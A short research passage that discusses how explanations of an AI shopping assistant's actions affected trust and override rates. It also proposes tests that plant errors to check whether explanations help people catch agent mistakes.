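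The preview and reason in the Patras shopping experiment resembled an action-process explanation. They raised trust but had no detectable effect on how often people overrode the assistant. A useful test of the new proposals would therefore plant different kinds of errors: a wrong step, a false assumption, and an agreement between agents that all relied on one bad source. Researchers could then measure whether each explanation helps people find the error it is meant to expose, and how many correct actions people reject.
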